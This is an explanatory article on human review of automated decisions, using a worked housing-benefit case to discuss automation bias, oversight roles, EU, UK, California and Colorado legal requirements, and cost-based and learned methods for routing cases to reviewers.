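# Human review of sensitive automated decisions, and the tools that help reviewers interpret model outputs

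## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of an automated decision?

Organisations use software to score, rank or decide cases that matter to people, such as whether a claimant keeps a benefit, whether a bank lends, or which job applicants get an interview. Keeping a human in the loop means arranging the process so that a person can examine and change an automated output before or after it takes effect. The reviewer is the person who checks individual outputs, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the affected person is the person the case is about.

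Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to engineering diagrams of supervisory control, in which a person oversees a remote machine. Sensors feed a controller, the controller drives the machine, and the sensors pick up the result. The operator is connected through an extension of this circuit. Wilson and colleagues object that a decision about a benefit or a loan has no such circuit, because information comes in from many places, a decision goes out, and nothing routinely returns to the sources. Once the loop is only a figure of speech, almost anyone near the process can count as being in it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm, and they deliberately include people who have no useful effect on that decision.

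### One case in a benefits office

Suppose Joan Petrie, a school cook, receives housing benefit from her city, and the amount depends on her income. Each month the city's benefits office uses a model to re-examine 1,000 claims.

The office first gathers Petrie's own declaration, her rent, and the wage records that employers file with the tax authority. She changed jobs in March, but her old employer kept filing wages for her until May, so the records show two jobs at once. The model uses these inputs to compute a score of 0.82, its estimate of the probability that she no longer qualifies. The office has set a threshold of 0.70. If the score is below the threshold, payment continues and nobody reviews the case. If it is at or above the threshold, the software recommends stopping payment and puts the case in a queue.

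A human reviewer then opens the case and either accepts the recommendation or overrides it, meaning he replaces or disregards it. If he accepts it, the office makes an adverse decision, one that takes something away from the affected person. Here, payment stops and Petrie gets a letter. She can appeal, and a second official will then look at her payslips and the date she left the old job.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claimants are ineligible. The model flags 120 claims, 80 of them correctly. The other 40, including Petrie's, are false positives, meaning the model marks eligible people as ineligible. The 20 ineligible claimants who score below 0.70 are false negatives. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. At 0.90 the model might flag only 50 claims, 5 of them wrongly, but it would then miss 55 ineligible claimants instead of 20.

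If a reviewer clears 30 of the 40 false positives but also mistakenly overturns 8 correct flags, wrong stoppages fall from 40 to 10, missed cases rise from 20 to 28, and total errors fall from 60 to 38. The reviewer can't correct the original 20 misses because they never enter his queue.

One likely cause of the ten wrong stoppages that he lets through is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. The score is high, the two jobs look like a reason, and he does not ask for the payslips. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that watches over the EU's own institutions, draws the consequence: in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a process in which people accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them is in effect an automated one. (European data protection law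 has its own tests for when human involvement is meaningful.)

Real figures can be far worse than these invented ones. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and, if they did not respond, took money from their wages and tax refunds, with no person involved. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 percent of the alleged frauds were still wrong. That is a high error rate, but the gap between the two rates is a poor measure of what the reviewers contributed, since the cases that reached them may have been different.

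### What makes a decision sensitive

Severity is an obvious consideration, since Petrie could lose her rent money. Reversibility is a separate one, because repaying her in June would not return a flat she lost in May. Crootof and colleagues note that the debate about delegating decisions to machines centres on decisions that are "weighty or irreversible", two terms that describe different cases.

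How much a person depends on the institution making the decision also matters. An applicant refused by one bank can try another, but Petrie can claim from only one city, and she may not know that a model scored her.

How contestable the facts are also matters. The EDPS notes that deciding whether a photograph shows an offence takes longer than checking that it shows a person driving, because it calls for judgement. It also describes a welfare case that software should hand to a person, in which income records conflict with the declared income or no document records the hardship. Petrie's case is close to this. Every figure in her file is a correct copy of what an employer filed, but the error lies in how the figures fit together, and the fact that would resolve it is outside the file.

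### Where a person can stand

A person can enter a case like this at several points, and the point largely settles which errors they are able to catch.

A caseworker who decides with advice reads the file, forms a view and treats the score as one input. She can catch the widest range of errors, including outputs that are right for most people but wrong for this one. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the risk of a medical treatment and assumes a transfusion is available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. She cannot easily notice how the score influences her own reading of the file, and she cannot see patterns across her colleagues' cases.

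Approving each output is a narrower job. The software drafts the decision, which takes effect only when a person approves it. An attentive approver catches whatever is visibly wrong in the file, but attention is limited. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI system, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were four small workshops about exam marking, but time also limits reviewers of other decisions. At 20 minutes a case, the 120 flagged claims would take one person a full working week, and all 1,000 would take more than eight weeks.

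Under an arrangement called deferral, the software settles the clear cases and leaves the rest to a person. This is attractive because it gives the reviewer time to think. But the reviewer never sees the mistakes the model makes with high confidence, because the software settles those cases itself. Deferral also depends on the software identifying the hard cases. The EDPS warns against taking that for granted, since a system can register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for handing the case over.

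Someone who supervises in aggregate reads no individual files. From monthly figures she might notice that wrong stoppages cluster among people who changed jobs in spring, a pattern no single reviewer could see, but only after Petrie has missed her rent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common labels for these roles: a human "in" the loop approves each decision, one "on" the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over" the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It recommends combining them according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or for vulnerable groups.

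The official who hears appeals has the advantage of evidence that nobody earlier in the process had, but sees only the cases that people appeal. A claimant who is wrongly cut off and does not understand the decision letter stays cut off, and no one appeals against a payment that should have stopped.

These positions also differ in what happens if the person does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a person a "gate" if no output can take effect without them, and a "switch" if the process runs by default and they can interrupt it. The caseworker and the approver are gates. The exceptions reviewer is a gate for 120 claimants and has no role in the other 880 cases. Baum and Laux use "oversight" only for a switch who is prepared and able to intervene, so someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judging it is not exercising oversight.

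To be in the loop, a person must be able to act before the output takes effect. A weekly check of letters before the office posts them can still save Petrie's rent, but the same check a day after posting can only help next month's claimants. A person can also act in advance, for instance by setting a rule that the software may never stop a payment while two records conflict.

### Bainbridge's irony

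Nearly all of these jobs involve watching a machine, which has long been known to be difficult. Writing about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, with little support. One of those tasks is to monitor the automation, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge asked on what basis the operator can decide that the machine's answer is acceptable if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision.

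She added that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who has only been monitoring may be out of practice when the machine fails, which is when the work is hardest. She suspected that the early automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

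A benefits office differs from a chemical plant in two ways. Petrie's file can wait a few hours, and when one flag in three is wrong, the reviewer has plenty of errors to find. The comparison gets closer as the model improves. When only one flag in 300 is wrong, the reviewer, like a plant operator, is monitoring a system that rarely goes wrong, and new staff will never have assessed a claim from scratch.

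### The task layer and the oversight layer

If no single position catches everything, a deployer has to combine several. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for doing so that separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer includes the task, the AI system, any people who do the task with it and the organisation's rules. In the benefits office, these are the model, the threshold, the caseworkers and the procedure for stopping a payment. The oversight layer consists of the people assigned to monitor the task layer and intervene, their tools and their place in the organisation.

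Oversight also differs by what the person can change. Real-time oversight halts or alters single outputs before they do harm, as when a reviewer overrides Petrie's stoppage. Systemic oversight looks at outputs in aggregate and changes the system, for example by retraining the model or redesigning the workflow. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The links between these types matter as much as the distinctions, because a reviewer who has seen three phantom second jobs and has no way to report them will go on correcting the same error every month.

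Gaube and colleagues work through a hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and scores applicants from 0 to 100 percent for fit. Poor audio causes transcription errors, more so for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower applicants' scores. The hiring manager gets a warning when audio quality is low and can assess the applicant independently. A technician monitors fairness measures across groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported pattern is unfair. Either can stop the scoring. Writing down the roles exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers. This case and the three others they tried (air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis) were desk exercises. They are evidence that the framework helps people find gaps on paper, but it is unknown whether deployers who use it make fewer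 errors.

The framework sets out three aims, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for example when the feed of tax records breaks down. In error detection, the person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them, as in the 30 rescues above. Synergy also requires the person to leave good outputs alone, often enough that the pair does better than either would alone, so the 8 mistaken overrides count against the reviewer. The pair's 38 errors are fewer than the model's 60, but for synergy they must also be fewer than the reviewer would make if he assessed all 1,000 claims without the model.

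### Four conditions for effective oversight

A deployer can fill every role in such a scheme with people who are unable to do the job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and identify four conditions a person needs to meet to reduce it.

The first is what they call causal power, meaning that the person can intervene and make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a tool that assesses university applications, being able to disregard the output may be enough. An option that only seems to work, such as an override that the payment software ignores, does not count.

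Epistemic access means having enough information to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it. Petrie's reviewer, for example, needs her employment dates as well as the score.

Their third condition is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines it, as does work dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. The EDPS restates this condition as agency, which staff can exercise only if they do not fear consequences from their employer for overriding the system. This version suits office work better, because reprimands are a more common threat there than intoxication or seizures, which are among Sterz and colleagues' examples.

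Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, meaning they have to want to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must both invite only the best candidates and correct unfair scores has reason to neglect the corrections.

A single workplace rule can strengthen one of these conditions and weaken another. If reviewers have to justify every override in writing, they may examine the file more carefully, but they may also stop overriding because accepting the output requires no written justification.

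How much information is "sufficient" under these definitions depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues regard this as a strength, but it doesn't help a manager decide how many minutes a case should get. They treat power, information and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Suppose Petrie's reviewer had 40 seconds and a screen without employment dates. On this account, he is not morally responsible for her lost rent, even if his name is on the decision, because he lacked the information. The people who set the quota and designed the screen may be responsible. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that failures in these arrangements are often outside the human's control, and that legal rules on responsibility should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

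## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Laws on automated decisions treat human review as either an exemption or a duty. Under some laws, the rules on automation do not apply if a reviewer takes a real part in the decision, so the deployer avoids duties it would otherwise owe to the affected person. This gives the deployer a reason to find the least review that a regulator will accept. Other laws require the deployer to supply a reviewer, without exempting it from any other duty. The deployer then benefits from collecting proof that it appointed and trained someone, whether or not that person catches errors.

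### The GDPR's "solely automated" decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, such as the loss of housing benefit. It allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A deployer that relies on contract or consent must let the affected person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

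A person can therefore review a case before the decision, in which case Article 22 does not apply, or afterwards if the claimant objects. In Joan Petrie's benefits office, checking every flagged claim takes a full working week, while checking only the objections would take half a day if one flagged claimant in ten objected. But the office needs a law that authorises automated stoppages before it can wait for objections, because it has no contract with Petrie, and consent is a weak basis for a public authority when people are rarely free to refuse. Without such a law, the process is lawful only if a reviewer acts before the decision, so the office has a strong reason to describe whatever he does as a decision.

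According to joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities in 2018, a token gesture by a human is not enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which a court applied a similar test. Four Uber drivers sued after the company's software flagged them for suspected fraud and they lost their accounts. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Because the burden of proof was on Uber, a deployer that wants to rely on its reviewers needs records of what they saw and what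 they had the authority to change.

The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a different way around Article 22 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes the probability that a person will meet their payments and supplies it to lenders. When a rejected loan applicant demanded more information about their score, SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision and the agency had only helped to prepare it. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not computed and the agency would have had no duty to explain it.

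After SCHUFA, how closely a decision follows the score matters more than who signed it, but the Court set no numerical threshold. The ruling is also awkward for credit agencies, because the legal status of their scores depends on how carefully loan officers at other companies read them.

### A pending change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The Commission's stated aim is legal certainty, since deployers can't easily tell today whether having a human available to decide rules out automation.

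Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposal to the Uber case. According to the study, Uber would have been in a stronger position because it could have claimed that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. Under the proposal, Uber would risk less by having no meaningful reviewer, so it would also have less incentive to pretend it had one, but its reviewers would not become any more meaningful. A benefits office would gain nothing from this part of the proposal because it has no contract with claimants.

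The change is not yet law, and the existing Article 22 applies until the EU institutions agree. An early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But a June draft of the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) contained an amendment to the article. The governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A month later, Duball reported that negotiations with the Parliament had not begun and that the responsible commissioner hoped for the Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027 (*McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026).

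### Why a click on "reject" did not count

The UK has already moved from prohibiting significant, solely automated decisions to allowing them under certain conditions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22B keeps strict limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A deployer may automate most other significant decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

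The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, looked at how about 30 employers used automated recruitment tools between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought the tools only supported their decisions. Software scored each candidate for "fit", and a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked by hand who went through. The ICO concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

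The ICO's case study describes a tool that labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone and can open each candidate's answers. She starts with the greens, may look at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before clicking "reject" for each one. Her click only puts the tool's label into effect, because she has not considered whether it was right for that person. The ICO's test is whether a human can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The manager may well have had the authority, but she did not use it for the reds.

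One hiring round can therefore include both human and automated decisions. A person decides to hire the successful candidate, but the rejections are automated, even though rejected candidates have more reason to want a human decision. So the ICO expects meaningful human involvement in the decision on every candidate. It also refused to count the work of managers and psychologists who help set a tool's weights as meaningful involvement, because they do it long before any particular person applies. A recruiter is meaningfully involved if they go through all the scores and answers, can also consult the CVs, and then decide on each candidate.

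The ICO writes that it "frequently" saw evidence of managers neglecting low scorers, but it does not say how many employers did this. It also cites a background-checking company's survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff, in which 37 percent said they automated rejections entirely.

Employers must now either involve a person meaningfully in each decision or treat the decisions as automated and apply the Article 22C safeguards. This removes some of the pressure to pretend that a person was involved. An employer with 5,000 applicants can let software reject most of them if it tells them and hears those who object. But until someone checks, an employer that wrongly claims human involvement still saves the cost of notices and appeals.

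The detailed guidance is not final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) was a consultation draft in March, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still called the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". By then the Information Commission had replaced the ICO, with the same role and powers.

### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and a business substantially replaces it when it uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must:

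- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the business does not have to give notice before using the technology, offer an opt-out, or answer requests for information about how the technology reached its result. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules do not bind public bodies, so they would not cover an office like Petrie's.

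An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* records many public comments on the removal of this wording, along with the agency's replies. Critics warned that companies would escape the rules by adding a minimal human step, as they said businesses had done under New York City's law on hiring algorithms. One proposal would have required reviewers to have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency declined, replying that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time to it, and that a business cannot "self-certify" its way out of the rules. Companies, by contrast, worried that a reviewer could never get through everything relevant, and the agency replied that a reviewer need not examine "all" information.

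Both answers are reasonable, but neither is in the text of the rule. A company can prove authority with a job description and knowledge with a training record. Analysis, which the British manager skipped when she glanced at her red candidates, is much harder to prove. A company and the agency could still disagree about whether 40 seconds on a file is enough.

### The AI Act's duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act takes the other approach. It covers systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide eligibility for benefits and those that score credit or rank job applicants. Adding a reviewer doesn't exempt such a system from the Act. A listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people, as the model that scores Petrie does.

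Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including through a suitable interface. Paragraph 2 sets the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or identify them for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

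| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The reviewer knows that late filings by an old employer can look like a second job |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | His screen reminds him that about one flag in three is wrong |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | He reads 0.82 as an estimate that Petrie no longer qualifies, and not as evidence of fraud |
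| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can keep Petrie's payment going, and the payment software carries out his decision |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | If the feed of tax records fails, someone can halt all stoppages while rents continue to be paid |

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. No other part of Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers.

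Under Article 26, the benefits office, as the deployer, would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

These duties go further than California's test because they cover the design of the tool as well as the person using it. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. The duties address two of them well, the power to intervene and access to information. They touch on a third, self-control, through the provisions on automation bias and support. They barely address the fourth, whether the overseer wants to reduce the risk, and that motivation may weaken if a manager rewards speed. Neither article sets a minimum time per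 case or a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A deployer can therefore have a complete file of training certificates without knowing whether its reviewers have ever stopped a wrong decision.

### When the duties start

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, credit and hiring. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, notes that the Commission wanted to tie the dates to the availability of technical standards, but the Parliament insisted on fixed deadlines.

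The treatment of existing systems may matter more than the delay. If a bank puts a credit-scoring system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Petrie's city could therefore run its present model for more than three and a half years without the Act requiring it to provide her with an overseer, and a bank that never redesigned its model might never have to provide one. This gives deployers a reason to buy early and then leave the system unchanged, even though such tools need correction as their errors come to light.

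The same regulation rewrote the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stricter requirement in Article 26 still applies, so the people who oversee a high-risk system must be competent.

### Colorado's review after the decision

Colorado repealed its AI Act before it took effect and passed a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) explains that the new law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or government services. A decision approved by a human is still covered if the score materially influenced it, whereas in California human involvement can take such a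 decision outside the rules.

The duty to review applies only after an adverse outcome. Within 30 days, the deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it. The affected person can then ask for the personal data behind the decision, have inaccurate data corrected, and request a meaningful human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The deployer must designate a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision.

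For someone in Petrie's position, the right to correct data may matter as much as the review, since a wrong employment record caused the problem. The reviewer would also start from her objection instead of the score. But the deployer can refuse a review that would cost too much to be commercially reasonable. A company that makes thousands of small decisions could argue that this applies, since a human review may cost more than the decision is worth to it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so individuals cannot sue under it. The attorney general must usually give the deployer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. The attorney general must also write rules on what the notices must contain.

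### What the affected person can ask to know

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know what went wrong. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this problem in February 2025 in Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun and Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer wanted to know what this covered.

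The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot exclude all such information in advance.

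Suppose the office told Petrie that her file showed wages from two employers in April and May, and that her payment would have continued if it had shown only one. She would see the mistake at once because she knows when she left the old job, but the reviewer might miss it even with the same information.

This part of the GDPR mainly covers solely automated decisions, so meaningful human review can put a decision outside it. Article 86 of the AI Act would fill much of the gap, because it applies even when a human makes the decision. It entitles a person to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must give this explanation if it relied on the output of most kinds of Annex III system and the person considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right's starting date is less clear. On paper, Article 86 has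 applied since 2 August 2026, because the EU's postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the postponed rules include those that make a system high-risk, so a claimant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably face the objection that no system yet counts as high-risk.

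## Which cases should a person review?

The GDPR, the AI Act and the American state laws specify when deployers need a reviewer, but not which cases to choose when there are too few staff to review them all. Routing sends each case either to a person or straight to its outcome. Most routing methods start from the confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to its output being right.

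### A rule based on cost

In 1970 Chow worked out when a recognition system should decline to answer. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c, the system should decline whenever its confidence is 1 − c or lower. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2. The system should then answer whenever its confidence is above 80 percent, so the decision is the same at 88 percent as at 96. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the loss from declining can vary from case to case.

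In an office, declining means sending the case to a reviewer, who costs money and also makes mistakes. Let p be the model's confidence, C the cost of a wrong decision, r the cost of a review and e the reviewer's error rate. Accepting the output unseen has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C. A review costs r, plus e·C for the reviewer's own mistakes. The office should therefore defer when

(1 − p)·C > r + e·C

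Suppose a wrong decision costs 2,000 euros, a review costs 30 euros in staff time and delay, and reviewers get 3 percent of cases wrong. The expected cost of a case with a review is 30 + 0.03 × 2,000 = 90 euros. The expected cost without one is higher than that when the model's chance of error exceeds 4.5 percent, so the office should defer every case with confidence below 95.5 percent. The model recommended stopping Joan Petrie's housing benefit with 82 percent confidence. Her case has an expected cost of 360 euros without a review and 90 euros with one, so it goes to a reviewer.

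Dividing both sides by C gives 1 − p > r/C + e. With r fixed at 30 euros, the threshold moves as follows:

| Cost of a wrong decision (C) | Reviewer's error rate (e) | Defer when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 euros | 3% | 95.5% |
| 2,000 euros | 15% | 83.5% |
| 150 euros | 3% | 77% |
| 200,000 euros | 3% | about 97% |

Petrie's reviewer made 18 mistakes on 120 flagged claims, an error rate of 15 percent. At that rate, her case only just qualifies for review. A cost of 150 euros might be right if the office counted only the clerical work of restarting a payment and ignored her rent, and the office would then stop her payment without a review. Choosing C means deciding whose losses count, and an office that sets a threshold by feel also makes that decision but doesn't record it.

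As the last row shows, the threshold never rises above 97 percent, however high the stakes, because beyond that point the reviewer makes more mistakes than the model. The rule gives no extra weight to having a person look at an irreversible decision.

The rule also applies to payments that the model would continue. A score of 0.30 means the model gives a 70 percent probability that the claimant still qualifies, which is also below 95.5 percent. If both errors cost the same, the office should defer every claim that scores between 0.045 and 0.955, whereas Petrie's office reviews only those at 0.70 or above. If wrongly continuing a payment costs 500 euros and wrongly stopping one costs 2,000, the range becomes roughly 0.17 to 0.98. The office then needs more certainty to stop a payment without a review than to continue one.

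### When there are too few reviewers

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer is always available. Suppose a larger office has 10,000 cases a month and four reviewers with 130 hours each. At eight minutes a case, they can review 3,900 cases. If 6,000 cases fall below 95.5 percent, the office is 2,100 reviews short.

The office can lower the threshold, say to 90 percent. Suppose 3,900 cases fall below that, and the other 2,100 have an average confidence of 93 percent. The model will get about 147 of those 2,100 wrong, compared with 63 if reviewers had decided them. At the new threshold, the office is acting as if a review cost 140 euros instead of 30. One more review would therefore save 110 euros beyond its own cost, and a manager who wants to hire a fifth reviewer can use that figure.

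The office can instead keep the threshold and shorten each review. Spread over 6,000 cases, the same hours allow 5.2 minutes per case. With the lower threshold, the total is 264 errors, 117 by reviewers and 147 by the model. Shorter reviews result in fewer errors than that only if the reviewers' error rate stays below 4.4 percent. If it doubles to 6 percent, the total is 360 errors. If a manager changes neither the threshold nor the staffing, usually the reviews get shorter or the queue grows.

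*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the downside of deferring a case to experts as dependent on how busy they are. Four reviewers together get through 30 cases an hour, so a case that joins a queue of 900 waits about a working week. The same case might be worth deferring when the queue is short but not when it is long.

### Learning where the reviewer is strong

Sending uncertain cases to people helps only if people judge those cases more accurately than the model does. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 AI-written sentences that raters had to check for factual accuracy. An AI rater was right on 87.7 percent of them, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6 percent. The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most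 common answer. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 percent or lower, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

That is about 30 more correct answers. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold from those that worked best on the same sentences. They attribute the gain to the fact that the confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning they matched how often the AI was right, and that people did not find the same sentences equally hard.

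The cost rule ignores the second condition, because it uses one error rate for every case. For example, two claims that the model would stop with 90 percent confidence each have an expected cost of 200 euros if nobody reviews them. One shows overlapping jobs, which a payslip can settle. Reviewers get 2 percent of such claims wrong, so a review costs 70 euros in total. The other belongs to a self-employed plumber with irregular invoices. Reviewers get 12 percent of such claims wrong, so a review costs 270 euros, and the office should leave the claim to the model.

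Learning to defer is a way of finding such differences in data. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train a classifier to predict the outcome and a rejector to decide whether to use that prediction or pass the case to an expert. Training requires past cases with known outcomes and samples of the expert's decisions. It aims to minimise wrong final decisions, whether the model or the expert makes them. Computers can't easily minimise a raw count of errors, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother function that leads to the same best rule, given enough data. In effect, that rule passes a case to the expert when the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

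When there are several reviewers, each case can go to whoever is most likely to get it right, but a reviewer who is better than everyone else at everything would then get every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by limiting each person's workload. One model estimates the outcome of each case. Another estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about it, and can learn this from past cases even if only one reviewer saw each case. A solver then assigns a batch of cases together to minimize the expected cost of errors within these limits.

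In tests on bank fraud alerts, this method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent compared with other methods. The nine analysts in each team were simulated, and their mistakes depended on features of the case. The method can therefore exploit regular patterns of error, but real reviewers may make less regular errors, and they change with practice.

Alves and colleagues also warn against training the classifier and the router together. Joint training does not penalize the classifier for mistakes on cases meant for people, so it performs worst on those cases. If two of the four reviewers are ill and the office lets the classifier decide their share, the classifier will be deciding the cases it handles worst.

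Most methods of this kind learn from stored data before they go into service. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) proposes learning each agent's strengths while the system is running, within long-run limits on workload. An office that tries this needs to find out which decisions were correct, but a benefits office may not learn this until an appeal months later, if at all.

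### When the model is confident and wrong

Both approaches rely on the model's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly estimated. Suppose a change in payroll software makes employers file late, and 500 of the 10,000 claims now show a second job that does not exist. The model recommends stopping all 500 with 97 percent confidence, but is right about only 70 percent of them. The expected cost is 600 euros per claim, but the cost rule uses the model's confidence and gives 60 euros, so none of the 500 claims goes to a reviewer.

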